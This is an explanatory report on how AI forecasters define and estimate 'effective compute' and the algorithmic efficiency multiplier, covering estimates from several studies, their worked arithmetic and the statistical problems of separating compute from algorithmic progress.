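# Effective compute in AI forecasting: a variable estimated from the capabilities it is used to predict

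## What effective compute is and which parts of it can be observed

AI forecasters use effective compute to measure two sources of progress, bigger training runs and better training methods, on one scale. It is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by a factor for how much less computation current methods need than older ones. Forecasters can predict how capable future systems will be by estimating how much effective compute will grow and looking at the capability gains that came with similar growth in the past.

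Effective compute is the product of physical computation and algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders can count the computation, at least roughly, but no one can measure algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from how far AI capability has risen beyond what added computation would explain, and forecasters then use it to predict how far capability will rise.

### Compute, capability and the shifted line

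Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes data. Almost all of that work is addition and multiplication. Training compute, written C, is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public records of AI models, gives a rule of thumb on its methods page *Estimation*. For language models of the usual transformer design, C is about 6 times the product of the number of parameters, the number of training examples (for text, word fragments called tokens) and the number of passes through the data. A model with 100 billion parameters that sees 2 trillion tokens once takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

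Researchers also need a number for capability. They can use loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, or accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) statistically combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. This report calls any of these a "capability measure".

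A scaling law describes how a capability measure changes with training compute while the method stays the same. For some measures, the relationship is close to a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The steepness of that line is the compute slope, k. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests thinking of the capability measure as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, because a straight line makes less sense for raw benchmark accuracy, which cannot go above 100%.

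When someone finds a better architecture or a better way of filtering the training data, the whole line in Ho's picture moves to the left, because developers can reach each score with less compute. The size of the move is the efficiency multiplier, A, which is defined only relative to a baseline method called the reference algorithm. Effective compute is A × C, the compute that the reference algorithm would have needed for the same result. The multiplier for a single improvement is called its compute-equivalent gain.

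Some invented numbers may help. Suppose the reference algorithm scores 100 points at 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A new method, also trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, scores 105. The reference algorithm would have needed half an order of magnitude more compute to get there, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So A is 3.2 and the new model's effective compute is 3.2 × 10²⁴. The rule behind this is

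score = 100 + k × log₁₀(A × C / 10²⁴), with k = 10,

and it predicts that the new method will score 115 with 10²⁵ FLOP.

If k is 5 instead, the reference algorithm needs a tenfold increase in compute to gain those five points, so A becomes 10. The scores and training runs are unchanged. A differs only because we assumed a different result for training the reference algorithm with more compute, a run that nobody carried out.

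The same shift can also be read vertically, as more capability from the same budget. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated progress both ways in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. For fixed training budgets, they found a median gain of about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own scale. Converting a vertical gain into a multiplier again requires k. Both readings assume that the old and new lines are parallel. A scale-dependent improvement, whose compute-equivalent gain varies with the size of the training run, changes the line's slope, so no single A is right at every scale.

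### Growth per year, as a factor and as a logarithm

Forecasts are mostly about growth rates, which can be expressed in three equivalent ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at 5× per year, which equals 0.7 orders of magnitude per year or a doubling every 5.2 months. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 0.7 is the base-10 logarithm of 5.

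Effective compute is easier to work with in logarithms because it is the product of compute and an efficiency multiplier, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If compute grows 5× a year and the multiplier grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. Doubling times cannot be added this way. Ho's best guess is that the multiplier grows about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If compute grows 5× a year, that interval implies that effective compute grows by between 1.0 and 2.4 orders of magnitude a year.

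Subtracting the algorithmic gain from the gain in effective compute, both in orders of magnitude, also gives the increase in raw compute. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-4 had between 10⁵ and 10⁶ times the effective training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from four years earlier, and better pretraining algorithms contributed a factor of 5 to 50. Subtracting 0.7 from 5 at the low end, or 1.7 from 6 at the high end, leaves about 4.3 orders of magnitude for raw compute, a factor of roughly 20,000.

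### Where the idea came from

The first well-known measurement came from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute it took, in successive years, to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. An answer counts as correct under this measure if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. They took open-source versions of later architectures, trained most of them from scratch, and counted the operations each needed to reach the target. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute overall. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady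 fall in the cost of computer hardware, would have cut costs by a factor of 11 over the same period.

This multiplier is close to the most direct measurement available. Old and new methods were both run to the same level of performance, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how performance changes with compute. Small choices still affected the result. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had also reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that the estimate would have been 30× instead of 44× if its creators had stopped there.

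They then combined the two trends. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The efficiency gain on the AlexNet task through 2018 was 25×. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in the effective compute available to the largest experiments. In logarithms, that is 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9 orders of magnitude, so raw compute accounted for about four fifths of the rise. If Ho's guess that efficiency grows 10× a year is right, efficiency now grows faster than raw compute.

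Hernandez and Brown rightly called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. The 25× came from image classifiers reaching a 2012 level of accuracy, and the 300,000× came from systems such as AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess. To combine the two figures, they defined effective compute through a thought experiment in which someone scales up the models of 2012 with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they match the systems of 2018. Nobody has run that experiment. They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge computing budget, but dropped the idea because no one could observe the answer.

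They thought 25× was probably too low. Machine translation had shown a 61-fold gain in three years, and the method cannot credit an advance that makes a capability possible for the first time, since there is no earlier system to compare it with. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary for general readers, compared compute in different years to dollars that need adjusting for inflation. The comparison is a good one, but an inflation figure depends on which goods statisticians include, and an estimate of effective compute likewise depends on which capabilities are measured.

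Forecasters quickly adopted the idea. Earlier predictions by people such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain, in operations per second. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain-like system, and converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute. Her median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050.

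*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term for a different quantity from A × C: the compute that runs automated AI researchers, multiplied by how much research each unit of it yields. Its rate of efficiency progress still comes from the literature on algorithmic efficiency, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself on a fixed amount of hardware, more than all the other inputs together.

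### What is on the record and what is not

Scores and release dates are on the record. Benchmarks have their faults, but a score is the result of a test that somebody ran.

Most training compute figures are estimates made by outsiders. If a developer publishes the architecture and the amount of data, anyone can count the operations. Otherwise, estimators multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed, and the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50%. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, 2,500 chip-days at a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilization give 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet and got answers within 10% of each other. For its estimates overall, it aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

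Secrecy makes this harder. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by their 90% confidence bounds, which are a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration. A factor of 31 is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or more than two years of growth in training compute at the current pace. For some models, Epoch AI has had to estimate compute from benchmark scores. It warns analysts to exclude those entries from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute, since including them would mean using capability to explain capability.

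The efficiency multiplier is not on the record at all. A typical study has a compute estimate, a capability score and a release date for each model, and A is what the researcher calculates from them. Rearranging the rule from the invented example gives

log₁₀ A = (score − 100) / k − log₁₀(C / 10²⁴).

An error in any term on the right carries over into A. If an estimate of a model's compute is ten times too high, A comes out ten times too low, but effective compute doesn't change because the two errors cancel in the product. Once the reference algorithm's line is fixed, a past model's effective compute is just its score converted into units of compute.

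### The residual

Economists have used a similar number since the 1950s. Robert Solow took the growth of an economy's output, subtracted the part explained by growth in capital and labour, and attributed the rest to technical change. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, or total factor productivity. More generally, a residual is the part of a measured improvement that the measured inputs do not explain.

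Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the parallel explicitly. They write C = A · T, where their C is an index of AI capability and their T is training compute. With C kept for training compute, the equation becomes

capability index = A × C,

and A is the index divided by compute. The index has to be on a scale where, without algorithmic progress, it would rise in step with training compute, which makes it effective compute under another name. If it grows 15× in a year while compute grows 5×, the researcher records a 3× gain in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues present this as the conventional model, and add that it is misspecified, because much of the progress so far has favoured large training runs.

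Moses Abramovitz was calculating such residuals at about the same time as Solow. In *Search for the Sources of Growth* he recalled naming the residual "some sort of measure of ignorance" because it clearly did not measure advancing knowledge alone. He later thought even that too generous and called it a lower bound on the ignorance. The efficiency multiplier deserves the same suspicion because it includes the effects of better data, luck and tuning towards the test, as well as every error in the compute estimates.

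AI researchers are in some ways worse placed than Solow was. He could weight capital and labour by their shares of national income, which statisticians measure separately from growth. No independent statistic measures the corresponding weight in AI, the compute slope, so researchers have to estimate it from scaling experiments or from the same records of released models they are trying to explain. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel saw an early version of this problem in OpenAI's 2018 figures. Garfinkel pointed out that, for the same record of capabilities, if compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit of it had been achieving less than they thought. Many readers had instead taken the rapid growth of compute as a sign that very capable systems were near.

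### Two ways to forecast

A compute-chain forecast projects training compute and the efficiency multiplier separately, multiplies them, and maps the product to a capability measure. Direct extrapolation instead extends the past trend of the measure itself. For example, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and a forecaster could assume that it will keep rising at that rate.

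Projecting compute and the multiplier at their past rates gives the same forecast as extending the trend in scores, even though the compute chain looks like the deeper method because it refers to causes. Suppose that, on the invented scale used earlier, where tenfold more compute is worth 10 points, the best score has been rising by 12 points a year while compute has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Compute explains 7 of the 12 points. The other 5 are attributed to the multiplier, which must therefore have grown by half an order of magnitude a year. Projecting both at these rates gives 7 + 5 = 12 points a year, the same as the original trend.

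Compute-chain forecasts and direct extrapolations can disagree when compute growth changes pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and applied it to OpenAI's compute projection. In that model, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month, at 80% reliability, 7 years later than simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. The delay depends on an assumption about what happens to the multiplier when compute growth slows, which a steady past trend cannot test. It is therefore an open question whether the two kinds of forecast differ because of measurements or assumptions.

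## How the efficiency multiplier is estimated from released models

Hernandez and Brown could retrain AlexNet and its successors, but outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4 because OpenAI has kept the training details secret and the training run was enormous. Most estimates for language models therefore start from public records of compute, release dates and scores.

When two released models from different years reached the same score, their records show directly how much compute the newer methods save. Otherwise the researcher has to estimate the compute slope and use it to convert a better score into saved compute.

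### Following the cheapest model to reach a given score

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked for models that reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI and kept only those graded "confident" or "likely".

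For a score of 30, the procedure goes like this:

1. List every model that scores at least 30, in order of release. There are 31.
2. Keep a model only if it took less training compute than every earlier model on the list. Five remain, the first from December 2024 and the last from September 2025.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and draw the best-fitting straight line. It falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed to score 30 fell about 17-fold a year.

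Scher did this for every multiple of five from 5 to 60, which gave twelve slopes. Their median was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year (16×). Their weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year (57×), which the title rounds to 60.

Most of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from one threshold. At a score of 45, the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year, and leaving it out would lower the weighted mean to about 25×. The first model to pass 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less. Scher points out that nobody found an order of magnitude of algorithmic improvement in that week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute.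 A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, over a year.

One critic suspected that models trained with a lot of compute, such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were causing the high figures. When Scher removed both and reran the analysis, the weighted mean fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the safer estimate.

Errors in the compute figures matter more here than in most analyses because the procedure selects the model that used the least compute at each stage. A model whose compute has been underestimated is therefore likely to determine the line. An early version gave about 200× a year because the compute entries for a couple of models were wrong.

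Scher also checked the result against two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and scored higher. An elevenfold reduction in that time is a rate of about 47× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, so some of the compute saved in training was used to answer the questions.

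The procedure uses capability data only in step 1, to decide which models belong on the list, and doesn't require knowing how capability rises with compute. The researcher must assume, however, that the first model to reach a score used close to the least compute anyone could have used at the time. This assumption can fail badly, as it does for Grok 3.

The result measures how fast developers catch up with what another developer has already done. That may be easier than doing it first, because followers know that the target is reachable and can train on the leading model's text output. Forecasters usually want to know what better methods will add to the most capable models, and Scher says the post doesn't measure this. Taking other studies into account, Scher expected catch-up of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

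### Putting the date into a scaling law

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a much wider set of models than the few that broke efficiency records. Its dataset covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's parameter count, amount of training data, publication date, and loss on one of three standard collections of text (two from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank).

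They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + G / N^α + H / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The term with N is the error from having a finite model, and the term with D is the error from having finite data. G and H are constants, and α and β set how quickly the two errors shrink.

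To bring in better algorithms, Ho and colleagues supposed that a parameter or a token does more work in a later year than in an earlier one. They multiplied N and D by exponentials in the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

L = E + G / (N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + H / (D × e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here n and d are the yearly growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the efficiency multiplier is the product of the two exponentials:

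A = e^((n + d)(Y − Y₀))

Fitting the equation means searching for the constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the recorded ones. The data don't describe the models' algorithms, so the rates n and d measure whatever part of the fall in loss is associated with the date and isn't explained by model size or dataset size.

The rate n is the yearly percentage fall in the model-size error at constant N, divided by α, the percentage fall in that error for each 1% increase in N. A smaller α makes the same drop in loss look like a bigger saving, as a smaller k did in the invented example earlier.

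In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, n + d is about 0.99 a year. Because e^0.99 is 2.7, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, or by half every 8.4 months. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to 6.3× down to 1.8× a year.

About 90 versions of the equation were each fitted repeatedly, leaving out one language model at a time, and compared on how well they predicted the missing loss. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. Pooling the ten best versions barely changes the central estimate, which becomes a halving of the required compute every 7.8 months, but it widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or an efficiency gain of 1.6× to 256× per year. Versions in which α and β drift over time, so that better algorithms change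 the steepness of the curve, predicted nearly as well.

Compounding the central rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a multiplier of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold, or 6 + 4.3 = 10.3 orders of magnitude. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues say they do not directly observe a gain of even 10,000× in their data, probably because nobody was training language models on huge amounts of compute in the early years.

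Ho and colleagues also used the equation to estimate the gain from the transformer, a 2017 network design that most language models today use. They added a term that lowers the error of every transformer by the same proportion. The compute-equivalent gain over other designs was 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 46×. A 7.2× gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate.

The study divided the credit between scale and algorithms using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms for 5 to 40%.

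This procedure measures capability by the loss L, on the left-hand side of the equation, and chooses every constant to fit L. It has to estimate α, β, n and d together from the same losses. Later models also tended to be bigger, which, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size.

### Estimating the slope before the trend

One way around that difficulty is to measure the slope separately, using models that share the same algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this in two steps, after building the capability scale described earlier.

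Ho, Denain and colleagues built the scale by giving each of 179 models a capability and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 recorded scores. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. As the gap between them widens, the score moves towards 0 or 100% along an S-shaped curve. This step does not use compute or release dates.

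They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k ln C + b

(The paper uses F where this report uses C.) The compute slope is k, and the height of the line is b, which represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Better methods raise b but don't change k.

The first step is to estimate k, which requires models that differ only in compute. Developers often train several sizes of a model with the same recipe, and three such families had enough public data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. At their average slope of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.39 units, about the difference on this scale between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

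The second step is to track b. Given k, each model's b is its capability minus k ln C. Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked b over time among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, which learn from a larger model's output. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year.

To express that rise as saved compute, take two models with the same capability. Then k ln C₁ + b₁ = k ln C₂ + b₂, so C₁ / C₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / k). For one year of progress,

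0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, and e^1.77 = 5.9.

The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 per year. That factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs so much between the three Llama families.

The estimate depends on the procedure even when the capability scores stay the same. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, gives 9× a year. Following the model that used the least compute within a narrow band of capability, much as Scher did, gives a median of about 10×. A single regression of capability on log compute and release date gives about 20×, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×. The two-step figure is more credible than the regression's because its slope comes from models that share a recipe. But Scher fairly objects that it rests on very few models, since the conversion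 rate applied to the whole industry comes from twelve models made by one company.

Capability data are used at every stage, first to build the scale, then to estimate k, and then to estimate b. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year. Subtracting 0.30 for the rise in b leaves 0.25, which at k = 0.168 corresponds to 4.5-fold yearly growth in compute. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 5× for frontier language models, but the agreement does not confirm the 6× estimate. Because b is defined as the capability that k ln C does not account for, the two contributions would add up to the total gain for any value of k.

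### Later estimates and how they compare

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added the developer to the regression. They used 809 non-reasoning models from October 2022 to March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They converted the scores to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which are not capped at 100%.

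On that scale, tenfold more compute was worth 0.789. Coming out in the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025) instead of the first (late 2022 to autumn 2023) was worth 0.692. The multiplier is again a gain over time divided by a slope:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 7.5

The 7.5× gain is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. Progress was not steady, though, as models from the period in between already had an advantage of 0.702, so the regression shows no further shared gain after that.

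The same records help explain why tracking the model that reaches a given score with the least compute produces such high figures. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period among the large developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. The 7.5× figure covers only progress that developers had in common, while the lowest-compute model at a given score tends to come from a company that is especially good at making small models. Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific advantages contributed about as much as shared progress to the 50-fold drop.

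Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI surveys the available estimates. The pre-training estimates all come from records of released models and range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. For the 2024 scaling-law study, Ho also gives a wider interval of 1.5× to 64×, based on a recalculation with updated data. As a rough check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute but scored far higher on MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro, which implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

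Ho's best guess of 10× a year is a judgement rather than a calculation. It also covers post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. Public data on post-training compute are too sparse to estimate the trend properly, but Ho cites a roughly 10× gain from the first reasoning models on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the group's running list of its work on the subject, includes no newer estimate of the overall rate. The most recent figure from elsewhere dates from October 2026, when Tadepalli pooled four estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. But that study is about how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run. Its main source, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. Looking only at open models, to remove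 the effects of competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves about 3× a year.

That 3× measures a saving in running a model, so it does not directly support the 3× from the scaling-law study, which measures a saving in training one. Either could change without the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the two side by side, along with a 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The scaling-law study remains a standard reference for policymakers. Based on a 2024 study, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, which matches the original interval of Ho and colleagues.

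A forecaster can't simply combine one of these rates with a slope from another source. Suppose someone multiplies Scher's 20× a year by compute growth of 5× a year and converts the product to capability with k = 0.168. The predicted gain is 0.168 × (ln 20 + ln 5) = 0.77 units a year, but the recorded gain, which the forecast was supposed to explain, was 0.55.

The intervals in the table below are not directly comparable either, because some reflect statistical error within one equation, some reflect the spread between model families, and some reflect a researcher's overall judgement.

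| Estimate | Saving per year | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× | Pre-training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× across model families | Training compute for a given capability, among the most capable models |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2–200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× | Least training compute to match a score already reached, 2023–2025 |
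| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) | Cost of running a model at a given score, net of hardware prices |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | About 3.5× (7.5× in total) | None given | Training compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, counting only progress that developers shared |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | All training compute, including post-training; a judgement |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Mainly the compute needed to run a model; pools four estimates |

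## Why it is hard to separate compute from algorithms in these records

The estimates so far differ partly because researchers can't tell from the records of released models how much of the improvement came from compute. Training compute grew fairly steadily from year to year, and algorithms seem to have improved steadily too. When two causes rise together, or are collinear, their combined effect isn't enough to work out how much each contributed. This is an identification problem, meaning that many different values of the multiplier fit the data about equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help.

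### Two divisions that fit the same scores

This example uses the invented scale from earlier. A hypothetical developer releases one model a year, and each model uses 0.7 orders of magnitude more compute than the previous one and scores 12 points higher. The last two columns divide the gain in score since year 0 between compute and algorithms, for two values of the compute slope.

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Score | If k = 10 | If k = 5 |
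|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 10²⁴·⁷ | 112 | 7 compute + 5 algorithms | 3.5 compute + 8.5 algorithms |
| 2 | 10²⁵·⁴ | 124 | 14 compute + 10 algorithms | 7 compute + 17 algorithms |

Both divisions reproduce every score exactly, but the multiplier grows 3.2× a year if k is 10 and 50× a year if k is 5. They also give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its old pace. If compute stopped growing, the forecast would be a gain of 5 points a year with k at 10 and 8.5 points a year with k at 5.

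A model that departs from the trend would show whether k is 10 or 5. Suppose in year 2 the developer also uses its latest methods to train a small model with 10²⁴ FLOP. That model would score 110 if k is 10 and 117 if k is 5.

Real records include small recent models, so compute and release date are not perfectly collinear, but they are close enough that estimates of the multiplier can vary widely, as an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a single line to capability and log compute for all their models, ignoring release dates. The slope was 0.22, which meant the multiplier grew 2.7× a year among the most capable models. They point out that this slope is probably too steep, because newer models had better algorithms as well as more compute, and the slope includes the effect of both. When they added release date to the regression, the multiplier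 grew about 20× a year, which implies a slope of about 0.12.

With compute growing 5× a year (1.61 in natural logarithms), the two divisions add up as follows:

0.22 × 1.61 + 0.21 = 0.56 units a year

0.12 × 1.61 + 0.37 = 0.56 units a year

The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the overall trend is not enough to distinguish a multiplier of 2.7× from one of 20×.

The 2024 scaling-law study has a similar problem separating two kinds of algorithmic progress. Its equation has one yearly rate of decline for the error from finite model size and another for the error from finite data, and neither rate differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 1,000 resampled versions of the dataset, a high value for one rate went with a low value for the other, but their sum was positive in 95% of the refits. The records therefore show that algorithms improved,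 but not whether developers learned to make better use of parameters or of data.

### Developers choose their compute

A researcher therefore has to rely on models that used more or less compute than was usual at the time to separate compute from algorithms. Those models are not a random sample, because developers decide how much compute to use and know things about their own algorithms that are not in the public records. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this affects the scaling-law study.

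The equation in that study makes the efficiency multiplier depend only on the date. Taken literally, this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than a university. Whitfill finds that hard to believe and adds a term, ε, for how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for the date:

effective data = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀) + ε)

As before, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the date, and d is the yearly rate at which better algorithms stretch the data. By definition, ε averages zero and has no trend over time. An equivalent term applies to model size, but Whitfill simplifies by supposing that the model is so large that only the error from finite data matters, and that the irreducible loss is zero. Taking logarithms gives

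ln L = ln H − β ln D − βd(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The researcher doesn't know ε and has to fit an equation without it:

ln L = constant − β̂ ln D − ĉ(Y − Y₀)

The estimated rate of progress is d̂ = ĉ / β̂. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more data, or less, then β̂ includes part of the effect of the missing term. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

Whitfill's theorem gives the direction of the error. It assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data lowers the loss, that algorithms have improved, and that the covariance between ln D and ε is not too negative. Under those conditions, the estimate of progress is too low when better algorithms tend to be used with larger datasets, and too high when they tend to be used with smaller ones.

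Suppose models trained on larger datasets also tend to use better algorithms. Both the data and the algorithms lower their losses, but the regression attributes both effects to the data. It therefore overestimates how much of the improvement over time came from larger datasets and underestimates how much came from better algorithms.

The proof also shows how large the error is. Let S be the covariance between ln D and ε, V the variance of ln D around its time trend, and g the yearly growth rate of datasets. In a large sample,

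β̂ = β(1 + S/V) and β̂(g + d̂) = β(g + d).

The second equation implies that the regression estimates the total yearly improvement correctly and can err only in how it divides that total. The first equation shows why collinearity worsens the bias from selection. If nearly all models from the same date use similar amounts of data, V is small, and even a weak link between data and quality can distort β̂ badly.

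### Which way the bias runs

Whitfill argues that dataset size and algorithm quality could be positively or negatively correlated across companies. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both take strong engineering. But a company with better algorithms may not need as much data. If Anthropic could beat xAI's best model using a modest dataset, and cared only about having the leading product, it would have no reason to use more.

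How researchers choose which models to record probably pushes the correlation between compute and algorithmic quality in a negative direction. A little over half of the models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* meet Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, which include a high training cost, many citations and a state-of-the-art score. An expensive model can qualify on cost alone, but a cheap one has to stand out in another way, such as by being unusually good for its size.

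Hidden differences in quality look large enough to matter. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for date and compute, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. They also found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which would make estimates of progress too high, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

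Their regression gives each of ten major developers its own average level of efficiency, which removes the part of ε that stays the same across that developer's models. It pools all other developers into three groups by average training compute, so lasting differences within those groups remain, as does the 41-fold spread between models from the same company. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. For all 809 models, shared progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5 over the period. Their coefficients for the 122 models from major developers imply a factor of

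10^(0.307 / 0.885) = 2.2,

and those for the larger half of these models imply

10^(0.799 / 0.467) = 51.

Selection could produce a gap like this, but so could improvements that are worth more in larger training runs.

### How large the bias could be

Whitfill simulated losses to see how much selection could matter, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the scaling-law study. The true values were 0.37 for β and 45% a year for progress in data efficiency, about half the rate Ho and colleagues had found. Whitfill drew ε from a normal distribution, kept it uncorrelated with the date, and varied its correlation with ln D from −1 to 1, running 1,000 simulations at each value.

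The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% a year when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, since they depend on how widely developers are assumed to differ. Still, a researcher could not tell from such records which case applied.

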